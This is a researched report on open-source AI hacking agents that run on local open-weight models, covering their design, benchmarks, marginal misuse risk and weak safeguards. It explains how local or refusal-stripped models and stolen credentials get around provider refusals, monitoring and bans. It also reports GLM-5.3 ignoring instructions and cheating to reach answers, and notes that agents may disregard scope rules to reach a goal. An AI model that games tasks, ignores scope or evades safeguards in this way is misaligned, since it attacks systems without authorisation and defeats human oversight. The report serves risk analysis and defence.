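# Open-source hacking agents that run on local models: misuse risks and safeguards

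## What an offensive security agent is, and what changes when its model runs locally

An offensive security agent is a program in which a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, looks for weaknesses in computer systems and tries to exploit them, working through many steps with little human direction. Security firms and researchers build these agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Many of the agents are free and open source, so anyone, including criminals, can download, read and change the code. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports "numerous incidents" involving agents of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations.

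OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on servers they control, where they can refuse a request or close an account. Some agents work without any such company. AIRecon, for instance, runs fully offline with a model stored on the user's machine. How much this helps an attacker depends on what the companies could have done to stop the attack and on how good the downloadable models are.

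### Penetration tests and permission

*CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The NCSC compares it to a health check that finds high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it.

A tester uses the same methods as a criminal intruder, and the law distinguishes them mainly by whether they have permission. Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to programs or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, adds that recklessness is not enough. The maximum sentence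 is two years. The offence does not depend on technique, so a break-in that a tester is paid to carry out at one company would be a crime if the tester knowingly did the same thing to another company without permission.

Testers therefore agree in writing, before they start, on what they may test (the scope) and how they may test it (the rules of engagement). The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a guide by and for practitioners, warns that testers who skip this stage risk legal trouble as well as unhappy customers. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008), a summary of the US government's technical guide to such work, states that even a covert test, which an organisation runs without telling its own IT staff, needs the full knowledge and permission of senior management. Testing can also disrupt the systems it touches, and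 Radack notes that organisations can rule out in advance any test known to knock a service offline. A human tester has read these agreements, but an agent has them only if its operator provides them.

Such software is dual use, meaning it serves defence and attack equally well, so it is hard to decide when supplying it should be a crime. Section 3A of the same Act makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to commit a computer crime with it. The CPS tells prosecutors to consider what the program does, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes, and who the supplier thought would use it, for example whether it went to a closed list of vetted professionals or onto the open internet. Posting an agent publicly without vetting its users counts against the author, though widespread legitimate use may count in the author's favour. Merely suspecting that some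 users will be criminals does not make the author guilty.

### How an agent works

A penetration tester usually learns about the target (reconnaissance), scans it, identifies vulnerabilities, exploits them, does further work once inside, and then writes a report. Older software automated parts of this process. Nmap scans networks, for example, and Metasploit delivers ready-made exploits. A human analyst still read the results and decided what to try next (T Y and Nath, 2026, *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*), whereas an agent makes that decision itself.

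The agent works in a loop. The operator states a goal. A program sends the model the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far, and the model replies with a choice of tool and instructions for using it. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next action. If a scan finds old software, the next action may be to check whether a known flaw applies; if the flaw is absent, the model tries another approach. T Y and Nath call this an observe–plan–act loop. It ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of budget or a human stops it.

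Designs differ in how they arrange the loop. HackSynth, one of the systems in T Y and Nath's survey, pairs a planner with a summariser that keeps condensing the history so that a long operation still fits in the model's context window. PentestGPT has a person check each action before it runs. Other designs use several agents, one to plan and others to scout or exploit. The US Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) uses IBM's definition of agentic AI, a system that can accomplish a specific goal with limited supervision, and all of these designs more or less fit that definition.

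An agent framework is the program that gives a language model tools, memory and a goal, and lets it act in repeated steps. When a framework automates stages of an intrusion, CISA calls it an agentic offensive framework. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) used the phrase a month before CISA's alert. The alert also calls the agents inside these frameworks "super intelligence" (SI) agents, but it means ordinary language-model agents, not machines that outthink people.

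### Framework, model and place

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, distinguish sharply between an agent's framework, which they call the scaffold, and its model. The framework is typically deterministic code. The model is nondeterministic, and users can often replace it after the tool's release. A framework's publication date is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it will be a year later. The reported success rates of Cochise, an existing research framework, were 16 to 25 times higher with the generation of models that arrived around November 2025. Happe and colleagues also imagine an author who builds in good safeguards against attacking the wrong target, but cannot foresee that a user will later plug in a stronger model that gets past them.

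The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private. These are the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and, with enough hardware, run it. People often call these models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the term is loose because most such releases leave out the training data and the training process. It also stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, cited dual-use risks (the model could serve attackers as well as defenders) when it released GLM-5.3 in stages. It gave access first to vetted security partners, then more broadly and through an online service,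 and released the weights for download only after safety evaluations.

A hosted model, whether closed or open-weight, runs on a provider's servers. Users reach it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A local model runs on hardware the user controls, and no outside provider sees the requests.

Hosting a model lets a provider control access to it through an API gate. The gate consists of accounts, sometimes with identity checks; terms of use; refusals; monitoring of what users send and receive; and bans. Providers can also filter inputs and outputs and limit how fast an account sends requests. The model's own refusals come from training, so the tendency to refuse is downloaded with the weights, while filters, logs and bans remain on the provider's servers.

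Four combinations of model and place matter in practice.

| Combination | Accounts and bans | Monitoring | Refusals | Repair or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed hosted model | Yes | Yes | Trained refusals and filters | Yes, for every user at once |
| Open-weight model on a provider's server | Yes, at that host | Yes, at that host | Trained refusals and any filters the host adds | Only at that host |
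| Hosted model reached with stolen credentials | Yes, but the account is the victim's | Yes, under the victim's name | Same as for any customer | Same as for any customer |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | No | No | Trained refusals, until someone removes them | No |

The provider of a closed hosted model controls all of its safeguards, but they don't always work. Happe and colleagues reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that users can get around the protections. The safeguards also block legitimate users. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in with Anthropic's Opus. The model refused, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

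A provider that hosts an open-weight model can also control who uses it, though the provider may not be the company that made the model. A ban achieves less in this case because the user can move to a more lenient host or run the same weights on their own hardware. The host can still see the user's requests until they leave.

Stolen credentials leave the gate standing and confuse it about who is passing through. In a case that Google described and SecurityBrief US reported, an intruder got into an organisation's cloud account with an exposed access token, switched on AI services there and asked for more graphics processors to run them. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* calls this a form of LLMjacking, the theft of someone else's paid access to AI. Identity checks are of little use here, because the account really does belong to a legitimate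 customer, who also pays the bill. Monitoring and bans still work, and Google disrupted several of these campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on Google's findings in September 2026, wrote that hackers were deliberately going after proprietary models in order to steal credentials. Open weights cost nothing to download, so at least some attackers seem to think the hosted models are worth the trouble. (An intruder who installs an open-weight model on a hijacked cloud machine is a mixed case: the cloud company can shut the machine down, but it would not ordinarily be reading the requests.)

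When a model runs on the user's own hardware, the only safeguard left is its trained refusals, and further training can undo them. Tse and colleagues write that the developer cannot observe how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace an attack back to anyone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on risks from advanced AI, adds that no one can ensure that existing copies receive safety updates.

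The remaining limit is hardware. According to Happe and colleagues, it confines most local users to small models, which are typically weaker than the best hosted ones, and until recently penetration-testing agents needed a frontier model behind an API to succeed. They also cite newer research in which small models get competitive results. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the very largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced attackers, since running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This protects less than it appears to, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the closed frontier. If that holds, attackers who can afford the hardware will be able to do locally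 in about a year what today requires a closed model.

The licence on a framework's code does not determine any of this. An open-source framework may send every request to a closed model in a company's data centre, and a proprietary one may run offline. Incalmo, a research framework in T Y and Nath's survey, is designed to work with different models, and CAI combines a wide variety of them. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026), drawing on an FBI notice, describes ARTEX as an open-source platform that attackers have turned against organisations worldwide. We cannot tell from the code being public whether a provider could see those attacks as they happened.

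### Marginal risk and the barrier to attack

Attackers had scanners and exploit collections long before they had agents, so the harm done with a newly released agent is a poor measure of the harm its release caused. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. The *International AI Safety Report* notes a high-level consensus that open-weight models should be judged this way. Marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

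Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without the open model, describes the defences that exist without it, gathers evidence that the release adds risk, assesses how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and Bommasani applied this procedure to cyberattacks and other kinds of misuse and found the research too thin to characterise the marginal risk. Two years later, Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such baselines.

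The right baseline depends on which layer is being released. A new framework should be compared with the scanners, exploit tools and other frameworks already in circulation. For new weights, the baseline is the hosted models, with their gate in place, and the open weights that people have already downloaded. Baselines also shift as new releases come out. Tse and colleagues point out that if each model release adds only a little to the one before, every one can look harmless while the total grows. The same problem applies to frameworks.

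"Lowering the barrier" is the usual phrase for what agents do for attackers, and it is too vague to test. It covers four separate questions:

- **Skill.** Can a person with little training complete an attack with the agent that they would fail to complete without it?
- **Money.** What does an attack cost, counting hardware and API bills, compared with the older way of doing it?
- **Time.** How long does it take to get from the start to a given result?
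- **Targets.** How many organisations can one operator work on at once?

The evidence on these is uneven. Happe and colleagues argue that the skill floor has dropped sharply and that pay-as-you-go billing has opened advanced attacks to people with small budgets. Their argument is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of how novices perform with and without an agent. CISA's alert addresses time and targets, but not skill or money. It reports that agentic frameworks increase the speed of intrusions, the number of organisations hit and the variety of routes attackers try, but do not change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. It gives no figures.

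Running the model locally removes some obstacles for an attacker and adds others. With a hosted model, an attacker needs some skill or patience to get past a refusal, and time and a new account to get past a ban. On the attacker's own machine, no provider can ban them, and the model refuses only until someone removes that behaviour. But the attacker has to pay for hardware up front and set it up, and the agent will probably work more slowly and on fewer targets at once than it would using a large provider's data centre.

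## AIRecon and METATRON: agents built to run offline

AIRecon and METATRON are free programs designed to work without relying on an AI company. Both use Ollama, a program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's computer. AIRecon attempts a whole penetration test, while METATRON only scans a target and has the model interpret the results.

### What the two programs do

A developer who goes by pikpikcu created AIRecon's repository on 5 March 2026, according to ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. Six weeks later, AIRecon had 385 stars and 63 forks (independent copies of the code) and was still in beta.

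AIRecon runs its security tools inside a container, an isolated environment on the user's machine. The container holds Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many hacking tools. The agent works through four phases (reconnaissance, analysis, exploitation and reporting) and moves to the next when its tools have found enough information to proceed. It can also start specialist sub-agents that each look for one type of flaw, or run several agents against different targets at once.

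Small models contain less knowledge than large ones. AIRecon tries to make up for this with an optional database of about 1.09 million security records, which the model can search before attempting something unfamiliar. AIRecon also keeps notes on which tools worked and what they found, and adds these to the model's input in later sessions without retraining it.

Soorya Thejas wrote METATRON for Parrot OS, another version of Linux for security work. Its GitHub README gives no release date, but the program can't be older than Qwen 3.5, the 2026 model family it uses. The user enters an address and picks from six standard reconnaissance tools, including Nmap, which gather information about a target but don't break into it. METATRON runs them and passes the output to the model, which lists likely vulnerabilities, suggests exploits and recommends fixes. The model can start more tool runs partway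 through, which makes METATRON a simple agent.

"Offline" here means that the programs don't use an AI provider. Both still need a network connection to reach a target, and both can search the web. What METATRON's model reads stays on the tester's machine, but the program also uses DuckDuckGo to look up the software it finds, and those searches leave the machine. In Cyber Security News' *METATRON*, Gurubaran KS credits the program with a "zero-exfiltration guarantee", meaning that data about the target never leaves the machine, but these searches are an exception.

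### Models and hardware

A model runs fastest when all its weights fit in a graphics card's memory, so memory largely determines which models a user can run. AIRecon's developer recommends four versions of Qwen 3.5, whose sizes are given in billions of parameters (B).

| Model | Graphics memory | Developer's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 48 GB or more | Best quality, most reliable |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 20 GB | Recommended for most users |
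| Qwen 3.5 35B, a variant that activates only part of the model at a time | 16 GB | For cards with less memory |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6 GB | Minimum, with frequent errors |

All the models except the largest fit on a single high-end consumer card. But the sample configuration file selects the 122B model, which needs more than 60 GB according to a comment beside the setting, so most people will have to change it before they can start.

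The developer expects models of 8B to 14B to get 20 to 40 percent of their tool calls wrong. Below 8B, models frequently make up tool output, invent vulnerabilities and ignore scope rules. These figures are the developer's guidance, and no published measurement supports them. At an error rate of 30 percent, only about 3 in 100 runs of ten tool calls would contain no error. A malformed call only loses time, since the agent can retry it. An invented finding is worse because the agent may spend the rest of the session building on it.

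METATRON uses a 9B version of Qwen 3.5 from which someone had already removed the trained refusals. It needs 8.4 GB of ordinary memory, which many laptops have. For weaker machines, Thejas suggests a 4B version, which is well below the minimum size that AIRecon's developer advises. Apart from the missing refusals, it is a general-purpose model, although Thejas describes it as fine-tuned for penetration testing and press accounts repeat this. The settings listed in the README control how much text the model can take in and how randomly it chooses words, but they don't change its weights.

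AIRecon users without a suitable graphics card can run the model on Google Colab, a service that lends out Google's computers, some of them free for up to 12 hours at a time. VPNCentral's *AIRecon Brings Offline AI Penetration Testing to a Kali Linux Sandbox* points out that the model is then no longer fully local, which changes how private the setup is. Google could also end the session. Help Net Security's *BlacksmithAI* describes a comparable open-source agent, Yohannes Gebrekirstos's BlacksmithAI, which works with models on the user's own servers or on an outside company's. With many such agents, then, the user chooses in a settings file whether to run the model locally.

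### The case for working offline

Confidentiality is the strongest reason to run these agents offline. A penetration tester collects information that a client wants to keep private, such as internal addresses, software versions and unpatched vulnerabilities. VPNCentral's *METATRON brings local AI-assisted pentesting to Linux with offline LLM analysis* notes that many organisations don't want such data to reach an outside AI platform. Some internal networks also block outside connections, which rules out hosted models.

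Local users also don't depend on a provider's decisions. A provider can change or retire a model, or block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found. Happe and colleagues worry that gatekeepers could unfairly limit who gets access.

Cost is a weaker reason to run a hacking agent on a local model than it looks. AIRecon's developer writes that commercial models become "prohibitively expensive" for an agent that may call the model thousands of times in a session. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, on 104 web-hacking challenges with GPT-5 as the model. One pass through all of them cost $27.71, or about 27 cents per challenge. A human penetration test typically costs $10,000 to $20,000, so a professional would hardly notice the API bill, though a hobbyist who scans all day might.

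Users can also get much of the saving without running a model locally. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares costs at advertised prices. A long simulated attack using 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which providers bill) cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On the developers' own servers, it would cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Users of local models pay no such fees but have to buy and maintain the hardware. Results also have to be checked, and according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a cheap model that produces many false findings can therefore cost more overall than an expensive one that produces few.

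Confidentiality is therefore the reason that requires a local model. With one, a tester can avoid sharing a client's weaknesses with an AI company, and an intruder can just as easily avoid sharing a victim's name.

### What the programs do to prevent misuse

Both programs come with a disclaimer that limits them to authorised testing and makes the user responsible for any other use. Neither checks whether the user has authorisation.

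| Safeguard | AIRecon | METATRON |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Yes, for the security tools | No, the tools run directly on the user's system |
| Check against a list of authorised targets | None described | None described |
| Human approval before each action | None described | User picks the first tools; no approval described for later ones |
| Destructive tests | Off until the user changes a setting | No setting described |
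| Saved history | Yes, with logs and resumable sessions | Yes, but the user can edit or delete any record |

AIRecon's container mainly protects the user. It keeps the agent from damaging the user's files by mistake, but it doesn't stop the agent from attacking the wrong company.

What AIRecon's feature guide calls "task scope enforcement" concerns the type of work and not the choice of target. The agent classifies each request as a single task or a full test, and its instructions are to stop after a single task. By default, a user who types only a domain name gets full reconnaissance. The boundaries between the four phases are soft as well: the program warns when the agent uses a tool outside its usual phase, but doesn't stop it. A safeguard that consists of instructions works only if the model follows them, and small models, on the developer's own account, often skip scope rules. The people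 with the cheapest hardware therefore get the least reliable safeguard. (A scope check that the framework enforces in code would not have this weakness.)

AIRecon also rejects vulnerability reports that lack evidence, such as a server's response, and flags low-confidence findings for a person to review. Its project site lists command validation among its security controls. These features should reduce false findings, which helps honest testers, but they don't establish that a test is legal.

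The saved sessions can help reconstruct what happened, within limits. AIRecon's session files can contain the cookies and tokens that keep a user logged in, which work much like passwords, so a stolen laptop could expose a client that had avoided the cloud for security. METATRON's history is a poor audit trail because the tester can rewrite it. The records of both programs stay with the user, and an intruder has no reason to keep them. Both programs are also open source, so a user can delete any safeguard.

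### What small models can do

Neither project's README gives a success rate. The closest evidence comes from research agents running on models of similar size, and *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the most striking results. It introduces TermiBench, a set of 510 simulated machines, each with one service containing a known vulnerability and up to seven harmless services. The agent receives only a network address or range and succeeds if it gets a shell, which lets it run commands on the machine.

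Mai and colleagues tested their own framework, TermiAgent, and an earlier one, VulnBot, on 230 of these machines. Each agent had five attempts per machine and needed only one to succeed. The table shows how many machines each combination of framework and model got a shell on.

| Model | Parameters | TermiAgent | VulnBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed, hosted) | Undisclosed | 91 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 685B | 128 | 15 |
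| Qwen3-30B | 30B | 118 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 116 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 131 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 137 | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 67 | 0 |

With TermiAgent, a 4B model that runs on a consumer graphics card got into 60 percent of the machines, slightly more than a model over a hundred times its size. The same 4B model got into one machine with VulnBot. A third framework, PentestGPT, got into none with any of the four models the researchers tried.

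TermiAgent does so well with small models because it leaves them relatively little to work out. Mai and colleagues packaged 1,378 public exploits to run automatically, with written instructions, and added 1,077 more from Metasploit. At each step, the framework also shows the model only the part of its history that is relevant to the next decision. The 30B model had 118 successes with both features, 83 without the packaged exploits, and 39 when it had the exploits but was shown its entire history at every step.

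In VulnBot, the researchers found that GPT-5 wrote longer and more complicated commands than the framework could execute, and a similar problem may have held it back in TermiAgent. The results from these two frameworks therefore don't show that a 4B model is a better hacker than GPT-5. In a second experiment, a simpler agent attempted 33 hacking puzzles. It solved 22 with GPT-5, five with the 8B model and three with the 30B model. The gap may overstate GPT-5's advantage, since Mai and colleagues suspect that its training data included the published solutions.

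Results from Dhakal and colleagues also suggest that GPT-5 needs less help. Codex, which has no special security features, solved 70 of their 104 web challenges in one pass with GPT-5, and 81 over two passes. They planted a new secret in every challenge so that a memorised answer couldn't count. They tested no local models, so their results don't show how a 4B or 30B model would do on the same challenges.

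Small models can thus apply known exploits when somebody has prepared the exploits and built a framework around the model's limits. There is much less evidence that they can work through an unfamiliar system on their own. Every TermiBench machine also had a known vulnerability that lets an attacker run commands on it, which a real target may not have. However, the Qwen3 models date from 2025, and newer small models are probably better.

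Two 2026 studies of ordinary computer work suggest that small models still lag well behind stronger ones. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small models with GLM-5.2 on command-line tasks, the kind of work penetration-testing agents mostly do. Even with up to 32 attempts per task, the small models left many more of the harder tasks unsolved. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested two open-weight models of about 30B parameters on 729 office tasks. When the agents worked through a web browser, Google's hosted Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 68.9 percent of tasks, Qwen 3.6 27B on 34.8 percent and Gemma 4 31B on 25.0 percent. Gemma's success rate rose to 46.1 percent when it could write commands instead of clicking through pages. Most hacking tools take written commands, so small models may be less handicapped at hacking than at other work.

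### Open-weight models that need a server

The strongest open-weight models are far too large for one graphics card. Sources disagree on the size of GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced in August 2026. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) puts its base model at 700 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 160 GB by the smaller estimate or 350 GB by the larger. An H100, a graphics processor made for data centres, has 80 GB of memory, so GLM-5.3 would need at least two H100s by the smaller estimate or five by the larger, plus memory for the text it is processing. A company or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent such a machine, but a teenager with a gaming computer could not run the model at a useful speed.

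AISI tested GLM-5.2, the model's immediate predecessor, in two ways. On 70 short tasks covering skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also ran it through "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the network comparison less because it rests on only a few simulated networks.

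GLM-5.2 also came close to hosted models in other tests, though results again depended a good deal on the framework. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that it solved 28 of 59 challenges in a test by the software company Graphistry, matching some setups that used closed models. Graphistry's own framework with Claude Opus solved 35.

Open-weight models fall further behind closed ones on harder tasks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice. The most capable closed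 models did so on about 20 of the 41, but their developers had switched off the safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. A joint evaluation by the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) also found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models.

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap again within weeks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits autonomously, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months before. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, so they have some interest in this conclusion. But CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

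In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading closed models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also covers this behaviour. A small model may lose track of AIRecon's scope rules, but switching to a bigger one won't necessarily solve the problem, because a strong model may disregard the rules to reach its goal.

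The developer of Beam, an open-weight model, reports less ability than this. It tested Beam on 50 of Irregular's challenges and rated its offensive skill "competent but clearly bounded" (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Beam can help with standard, known types of exploitation but can't carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish. Mai and colleagues' results suggest roughly the same about small models.

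### How many months behind?

Researchers usually measure the gap as the number of months between the release of a new open-weight model and that of the older closed model that scored about the same. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, using an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from several cyber benchmarks. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review of AI in vulnerability research, looked instead at results on real software and found that open-weight models had followed closed ones within months at discovering vulnerabilities and proving them real.

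The measured lag depends partly on the choice of tests. Open-weight models do relatively well on short, self-contained tasks, so the lag looks shorter on benchmarks made up mostly of those tasks. In AISI's study, it was four months on short tasks and nearly seven on the network. Four to seven months is a fair summary, and it is shorter than the 6 to 12 months that researchers gave for open-weight models in general.

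The AISI and Epoch AI estimates concern the best open-weight models, which need a server. Neither covers models that fit on one graphics card, such as those AIRecon and METATRON use, and the lag for those models is probably the most useful number missing from this literature. It must be longer, since small models trail GLM-5.2, which itself trailed the frontier. An attacker with server hardware may therefore get something like today's hosted capability in about half a year, while one with a gaming computer will wait longer.

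### Has anyone used a local model in an attack?

The best-known candidate, PromptLock, turned out to be a university project. In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET called it the first known AI-powered ransomware (malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment). ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, and had no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that fits on one graphics card, through Ollama, which AIRecon and METATRON also use. Each time PromptLock ran, the model wrote new scripts to search the victim's files and decide what to steal or encrypt.

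Researchers at New York University then identified PromptLock as their own prototype. They had built it to study whether a language model could run a ransomware attack, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. PromptLock is therefore evidence that the design can work in a laboratory. It is also a reason not to read too much into a sample, because a company that specialises in malware first mistook the academic experiment for a criminal's work in progress.

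The tests and project documents described above contain no confirmed intrusion by an agent whose model ran on the attacker's own hardware. This is only weak evidence that none has happened. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report abuse of their own hosted models, but no company could write such a report about a local model. Victims see scans and break-in attempts, which look much the same whether the model runs in a data centre or on the attacker's own computer. Investigators would probably have to seize that computer, or find a server the attacker had left exposed, to know for certain where the model ran.

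Public vulnerability records offer a rough check on the overall effect of AI, local or hosted. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of these records and found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and the first attacks on it had not noticeably changed. If local agents had already made exploitation much faster in general, that time should have shortened. This measure would not detect a modest number of additional attacks, or attacks on old, well-known vulnerabilities, the kind that small models have so far proved able to exploit.

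## From scanners and Cobalt Strike to HexStrike AI and Villager

AIRecon and METATRON run security tools that anyone could download long before a language model could use them. Gordon Lyon released the scanner Nmap in 1997, and H. D. Moore started the exploit collection Metasploit in 2003. In 2012 Raphael Mudge began selling Cobalt Strike, a program for controlling machines after a break-in. All three were meant for security testers, but criminals adopted them too. Their history is the natural baseline for judging HexStrike AI and Villager, two free frameworks for AI agents that alarmed security companies in September 2025.

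### What the older tools leave to a person

Network scanners such as Nmap send traffic to a set of addresses and list which machines answer and what services they seem to run. A vulnerability scanner compares those services with a catalogue of known flaws and lists possible weaknesses. Many entries are wrong. For example, a server may announce an old version number even though its owner has installed the fix. A person therefore has to work out which weaknesses are real and which are worth pursuing.

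Metasploit stores exploits in a common format. The user picks one, enters the target's address and chooses what should run if the exploit works. Without Metasploit, a tester often has to find someone else's exploit code and repair it. Metasploit removes most of that programming, but the user still has to know which exploit fits the target and what went wrong if it fails.

Attackers mostly use Cobalt Strike after they have broken into a network, which criminals often do by some other route, such as a phishing email. The operator puts a small program on each captured machine and controls them all from one console, for instance to copy files or try to break into a neighbouring machine.

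An agent framework lets a model make many of these decisions. HexStrike AI connects a language model to a large set of existing security tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to outside software. Check Point, a security company, read the source code and reports in *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) that HexStrike presents each tool to the model as a function. The model can request an Nmap scan with a few settings and get the results back, so nobody has to run Nmap or read its output by hand. HexStrike has no model of its own, so users connect one such as Claude or GPT.

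The model also picks which tool to use next. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an operation in which HexStrike switched between two reconnaissance tools based on its own reasoning. The operator had added a memory system that kept a current record of the target's exposed systems, so the agent could build on its earlier findings.

Villager goes further in planning. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) describes how it splits a goal into subtasks, runs the independent ones at the same time and asks the model for a new plan when a subtask fails. In the paper's scenarios, Villager starts a WordPress scanner if it finds a WordPress site, and switches to an automated browser if it finds an interface meant for other programs. The paper gives no success rate, and both authors work for Straiker, which sells security for AI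 systems.

| Type of tool | What it does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, such as Nmap | Finds machines and services, and may list possible weaknesses | Judges which results are real and worth pursuing |
| Exploit framework, such as Metasploit | Runs a packaged exploit | Picks the exploit and target, and works out why it failed |
| Post-intrusion tool, such as Cobalt Strike | Controls machines after a break-in | Gets in, then decides where to go next |
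| Agent framework, such as HexStrike AI or Villager | Lets a model choose tools, read their output and change the plan | Sets the goal, connects a model and checks the results |

Automated attack tools existed before AI agents. In January 2018 a pseudonymous developer released AutoSploit, a script that took addresses from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and tried Metasploit exploits on them. The security writer Richard Bejtlich objected that there was no good reason to put mass exploitation within reach of unskilled attackers. But AutoSploit tried exploits more or less blindly. It could not use a failed attempt to choose a more suitable exploit, and it doesn't seem to have become an important criminal tool.

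An agent therefore adds judgement, which novices lack and experts can apply to only a few targets at a time. CISA observes that these frameworks raise the speed and number of attacks while the techniques stay the same. This fits well with experts using agents to attack more targets, but it's weaker evidence that novices are now doing things they could not do before.

### Exploit code and attack volume

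The effect of a tool's release on the number of attacks is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same period without the release. The closest evidence is about individual vulnerabilities.

Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the public knows about them. They used records of files on 11 million computers to find attacks that came before each flaw was disclosed. A few attackers had been using each flaw quietly, but after disclosure many others joined them, and the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. That figure measures the effect of making the flaw public, which also lets defenders fix it, and doesn't isolate the effect of publishing working code.

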